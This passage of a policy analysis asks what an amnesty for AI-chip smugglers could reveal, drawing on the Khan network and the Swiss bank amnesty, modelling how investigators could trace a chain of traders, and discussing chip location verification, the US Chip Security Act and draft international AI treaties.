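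The threat of prosecution was weakest in Khan's case, since he was a national hero and his government didn't want a trial that might embarrass it. The Swiss banks faced a much more credible threat. Shortly before their deadline, the U.S. Department of Justice (2013) warned that information from others might expose any bank that stayed silent. Thousands of American clients had by then named their banks under the earlier amnesty for account owners, which strengthened the threat behind the later amnesty for banks.

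Intermediaries and owners also supplied different information. One bank's books could cover hundreds of clients, including those who would never have confessed. The owners could explain why they had set up a company in Panama and whose idea it was. Offering terms to both groups let investigators check each group's information against the other's, and the discount for each client who confessed led the banks to encourage clients to come forward to the IRS.

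### Where the parallels with chips fail

The IAEA had physical evidence that chip investigators will rarely get. Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on equipment in Libya and compared them with centrifuge parts that Pakistan supplied to the agency in 2005. The match supported Libya's claim that the contamination had come from abroad. A chip's serial number identifies it better than a particle could, but someone has to read it. China is very unlikely to invite American inspectors into its data centres, since its companies want to go on using the chips, whereas Libya wanted to prove that it had ended its weapons programme.

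The Swiss banks were also easier to pressure than most chip resellers. They had licences, long-term customers and a need to do business in dollars. Their regulator encouraged them to take part, and the Swiss government had assured Washington that Swiss law would allow it. A reseller that exists for three deals can close before the deadline, and Chinese law restricts handing over records stored in China. A small reseller may also have only a folder of invoices and a phone, whereas banks keep their accounts in a standard form that an examiner can search.

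An American with a hidden account who paid the penalty could keep the rest of his money and use it openly, an incentive that buyers of smuggled chips don't have. Most of these account owners also lived in the United States and filed tax returns there, which gave the GAO records to match. A company in Shenzhen files nothing with the US government, so nobody could run a similar search for chip buyers who had quietly started to comply.

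Cartel members usually know each other because they have to agree on a price, so the first to confess can often describe the whole group. A chip trader may know only his supplier and his customer, so one confession might reveal only two links of a six-link route. Anyone tracing chips also has to follow each batch to its next owner, whereas prosecutors can prove a cartel case without finding every product sold at the inflated price.

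## What could an amnesty for chip traders reveal, and what would stay hidden?

Nobody appears to have proposed an amnesty for chip traders. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of one in any country's law, in the chip bills before the US Congress or in research on international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposed agreements into categories, none of which is an amnesty. Five of the agreements include whistleblower protection and two include detecting illegal chip trade. We therefore have to infer what an amnesty might reveal from similar proposals and from what traders are likely to know.

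### Proposals for finding existing chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would move most AI chips into monitored data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The treaty would require each country to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two eight-chip servers.

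Governments would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, server builders and distributors. They would also watch the black market, including repair shops. They would offer to pay owners who sold their chips or moved them to a monitored site, and would buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

The researchers rate each method by the size of the cluster it is meant to find, from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

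| Method | For authorities searching their own country | For other countries checking the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Very useful at 1,000 and above, somewhat useful below | Very useful at every size |
| Paying owners to store or surrender chips | Very useful at 16 and 100, somewhat useful at 1,000 | Somewhat useful at every size |
| Black-market monitoring | Very useful at 16 and 100, somewhat useful at 1,000 | Very useful from 16 to 10,000 |
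| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful at every size | Very useful at every size |
| Tracking through chip software | Somewhat useful at 16 and 100 | Somewhat useful at 16 and 100 |

Nobody has tested these ratings, but they suggest an amnesty would help most with small clusters. Satellites are little use for a cluster of 100 chips, where the researchers rely more on payments and knowledge of the black market.

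One argument for expecting whistleblowers under an AI treaty is that countries would sign it only if fear of AI were already widespread. That fear isn't widespread today, and a smuggler in 2026 probably cares more about prison and money.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a "census" of existing chips. They want new AI chips to include a tamper-resistant processor that can prove to other countries how the chip has been used. Older chips wouldn't have one, so officials would list them from chipmakers' records and any government registries. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that the registered owners still had them.

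Aarne and Petrie expect the census to cover a very high share of chips fairly easily, since a small number of multinational companies hold most of them. They are probably right about the world total, but if smuggled chips are only about 3% of it, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, a census could find 96% of all chips and still miss every smuggled one. In a case like Super Micro's, a visit could show that servers were gone from the registered owner's site, but inspectors would need someone from the trade to tell them where the servers went.

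Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments should start looking for stockpiles of chips now, at home and abroad, or they may lose the ability to restrain AI later. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, and warns that smuggled chips may have no formal records at all. The prosecutions suggest a slightly more hopeful picture, in which many smuggled chips do have records, but the records are false, in another country or on a trader's phone. An amnesty could bring out records like these, but for a cash deal with no paperwork it could produce only a trader's recollection, which is harder to check.

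American proposals are closer to rewards for informants than to an amnesty. The Senate's chip bill includes a reward scheme modeled on one for securities fraud. That earlier scheme has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* by IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Grunewald and a colleague, Tim Fist, wanted chip exporters to audit their distributors' sales data regularly and let employees report smuggling anonymously. These measures could reveal some of the same sales as an amnesty, but traders who described their own part would still risk punishment.

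### A chain of five traders

Suppose a batch of servers passes through five traders in four sales. Investigators can document a sale if either the seller or the buyer discloses it, so they can follow the whole chain unless two neighbouring traders both stay silent.

Let *p* be the chance that a trader discloses and *q* = 1 − *p* the chance that he stays silent, and suppose for now that each trader decides independently. The chain is complete in these cases:

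- Nobody is silent, which can happen in one way.
- One trader is silent, which can happen in five ways.
- Two traders who aren't neighbours are silent, which can happen in six ways.
- The first, third and fifth traders are silent, which is the only way to have three silent traders without two of them being neighbours.

If four or five traders are silent, at least two of them must be neighbours. The chance of documenting the whole chain is therefore

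*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴*q* + 6*p*³*q*² + *p*²*q*³

At *p* = 50%, all 32 combinations of silence and disclosure are equally likely and 13 of them work, which gives 41%. The formula gives about 6% if each trader has a 20% chance of disclosing, and 87% if the chance is 80%.

Investigators are much more likely to trace the whole chain when either the buyer or the seller can disclose each sale. If they could use only the sellers' accounts, all four sellers would have to disclose, and at *p* = 50% the chance would fall from 41% to about 6%. Shorter chains are easier to trace. With three traders and two sales, the chance is 23% at *p* = 20%, 63% at *p* = 50% and 93% at *p* = 80%.

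Even an amnesty that few traders joined would reveal many separate sales. At *p* = 20%, investigators could expect to document 36% of sales (1 − 0.8²) but to follow only one chain in seventeen from end to end.

Real traders influence each other, so independence is a poor assumption. The table compares the original result with three other possibilities.

| How traders decide | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 80% |
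|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6% | 41% | 87% |
| All together, out of loyalty | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| In a race, where a disclosure nearby changes a silent trader's mind half the time | 17% | 61% | 94% |
| The last two never disclose: chance of documenting the first three sales | 7% | 38% | 77% |

Loyal traders, such as relatives or long-standing partners, give investigators the whole chain or nothing. At *p* = 20%, investigators recover more chains in full when traders are loyal than when they decide independently. However, they learn of only 20% of the sales instead of 36%, and they learn nothing about 80% of the chains instead of 33%. Once *p* is above roughly 65%, loyalty also reduces the number of chains recovered in full.

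The race in the table has one round. Each trader first decides independently whether to disclose, and then any silent trader next to one who disclosed has a 50% chance of coming forward too. This second chance helps most when few traders would have disclosed otherwise, but it works only if those who come forward later still get some benefit. If an amnesty protected only the first trader to come forward in each chain and the others then kept quiet, investigators could document at most two of the four sales.

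In the last row, the final two traders are in China and never disclose, perhaps because Chinese law stops them, so investigators can never document the sale between them. They can document all of the other three sales only if the third trader and at least one of the first two disclose, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *q*²).

In the model, a false disclosure counts the same as a true one. To compare both sides' accounts of every sale, investigators would need all five traders to come forward, which happens only 3% of the time at *p* = 50%. Traders also split and combine batches, so two documented sales may concern different servers. But a large dealer takes part in many chains. If he discloses, investigators learn about his part in all of them, so it would be worth offering him better terms than someone who handled ten servers once.

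### What traders know

| Information | Does the trader know it? | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, customer, model, quantity, price and date | Usually, though the customer may have used a false name | Remains good evidence of the sale |
| Bank accounts and carriers | Usually | Harder to check once banks and carriers discard their files |
| Serial numbers | Sometimes | Remain useful unless someone alters them |
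| Delivery address | Usually, but it may belong to a freight forwarder | A forwarder's warehouse may be out of date within days, a data centre after years |
| Present location | Rarely, unless he still services the machines | Changes whenever the owner moves or sells them |
| What the chips are used for | Little beyond what the buyer told him | Can change from one day to the next |
| Later resales | Usually only rumours | Each one makes his own records less useful for finding the chips |

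An amnesty for traders would therefore be much better at reconstructing the trade than at finding the chips. It could identify front companies, brokers and the first buyers in China, and show whether anyone at a supplier knew about the diversion. But the current owner is the one who knows where a chip is and what it is being used for, and may never have met the trader who brought it into the country.

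A delivery address would still help a lot in finding small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to run about 100 H100s. A cluster of that size fits in a 12-metre container and needs no unusual cooling equipment outside. Searching all those sites for one would be hopeless, but an address reduces the search to one building. An address could help with bigger sites too, since Koopmanschap and Barten think a government determined to hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed.

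Nobody has measured how often smuggled chips change hands. If a fifth of them move to a new site each year, 80% of their recorded addresses would still be correct after one year, 51% after three and 33% after five. If two-fifths move each year, only 22% would be correct after three years. At either rate, addresses from 2023 would already be unreliable, although an investigator could ask the owner at the old address who bought the machines.

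The chips also become less important as newer ones come out. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales have, today's chips will make up 40% of the total in a year and 16% in two. Old chips matter for longer in China, where buyers can't freely replace them with the newest models. Even so, an amnesty that took three years to negotiate would mostly reveal where obsolete chips had gone.

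### Checking a chip's location

New chips could report roughly where they are, which would give investigators current location data that traders lack. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip is.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a genuine answer from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. Southern China is about 2,500 kilometres away, and an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can cause the delay.

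Satellite navigation wouldn't work as well, because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The delay method also doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could fool this check by using unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is, or by taking control of one of the trusted servers. A strict time limit helps against fast lines, since no cable can carry a signal from China to Kuala Lumpur and back in 5 milliseconds. The limit doesn't help if the server reports false times.

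The cost seems small. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have tried a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on the B200's generation of chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require checks on where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

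Inspections or statements from companies could satisfy the bill without signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement would have much the same weakness as an end-user statement. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill describes the inspections as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to rearrange the evidence.

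The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 its American trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when journalists asked it to confirm Foster's account.

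Supporters are trying to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills that probably includes it (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Jensen Huang acknowledged the smuggling at a hearing that day (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026), which makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that the checks are unnecessary. The act had not become law by that date.

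Even if the law passes, it will do little to find chips already in China. Scher and colleagues point out that existing chips would need a software update before they could report their location, and that owners could refuse it. Governments could bundle the update with security fixes that owners want, but someone with a smuggled server can go without the fixes or keep the server offline.

The bill covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country after the requirement begins. A Malaysian company that resells an old H100 in 2028 might therefore have to add a check to it. An honest company would probably do so, but the rule gives a dealer in Shenzhen no reason to comply.

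Location checks could still help with old chips indirectly. If most lawful owners installed the update but none of the 800 chips that one Thai company bought ever responded, investigators would have good reason to visit that company. The random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose would work even without the update, since owners would have only 24 to 48 hours to send a chip to an American embassy or similar office. Both methods could show that chips were missing, but investigators would then need a trader's records to find out who had taken them.

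### An amnesty from the United States alone

An American amnesty would probably appeal most to companies that want to keep buying American technology, such as distributors and established resellers in Singapore or Malaysia. They would know about the early sales and often the first buyer in Hong Kong or mainland China. Investigators would then be close to the situation in the last row of the five-trader table, where they can document the first three sales but never the fourth.

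An amnesty could reveal how the chips got from Southeast Asia to China, which is the biggest gap in the American prosecutions. It might also settle whether the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres went to China at all. But it would reveal little about which Chinese companies have the chips today, because few dealers in China would have reason to apply.

### An amnesty from China

China's government could reach the present owners, but it has less to forgive, mainly false customs declarations and unpaid tax. It could probably learn more by ordering owners to register their chips and promising not to investigate how they got them. It could check the registrations against tax invoices, such as those showing Sharetronic's server sales.

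A register like this would show where the chips are now, which traders' records can't do. But China would have little reason to share it while the United States was trying to cut off the supply. Chinese officials could get a good estimate of the country's computing power, while outsiders might learn nothing.

### An amnesty under an agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would have a reason to show the other where its chips were. Traders outside China could disclose the chips they had sold into the country, and owners inside China could register the chips they held. Beijing could also give the official consent that its data law requires.

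Suppose foreign traders provide serial numbers for 100,000 chips sold to Chinese buyers, and owners in China register 70,000 of them. The other 30,000 may have broken down, left the country or gone into a secret data centre. Inspectors would have a list of the missing chips and the names of their last known buyers. If the traders had recorded only quantities, the comparison would be much weaker, because officials could count resold batches twice.

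In return for registering, the draft treaty would also let owners keep their chips in a monitored data centre and use them openly for permitted work, such as running existing AI models. An American amnesty can't offer this to a Chinese company.

The treaty might also give traders some protection. Scher and colleagues' draft bars governments from retaliating against suppliers who report hidden chips in good faith, including by prosecuting them, and requires countries to offer them asylum. But it is unclear whether this would protect a trader from punishment for his own illegal sales or only for reporting them. The researchers also considered paying whistleblowers, and noted that a government might see this as paying its citizens to betray it.

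The draft treaty's conflicting rules on disclosure could also deter traders. The treaty's technical body would have to keep a whistleblower's identity secret except when disclosure was strictly necessary, but it would also have to give the United States and China all the information it received. A dealer in Shenzhen who wanted to report a secret military cluster would need to know which rule took precedence.

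Traders would also need their protection to outlast the treaty. Under the draft, a country could leave after giving a year's notice, and its prosecutors might then have thousands of signed confessions. Each government would have to write this protection into its own law, so that leaving the treaty wouldn't cancel it.

A government that wanted to cheat could leave its secret projects out of the register. Foreign traders' records would then be one of the few independent checks, especially for clusters too small for satellites to find. Scher and colleagues recommend gathering information about other countries' chips before an agreement takes effect, so that it can be compared with the official declarations. An American amnesty could supply that information even if China took no part, provided that traders had kept serial numbers and the United States acted before too many of the chips had moved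 again.
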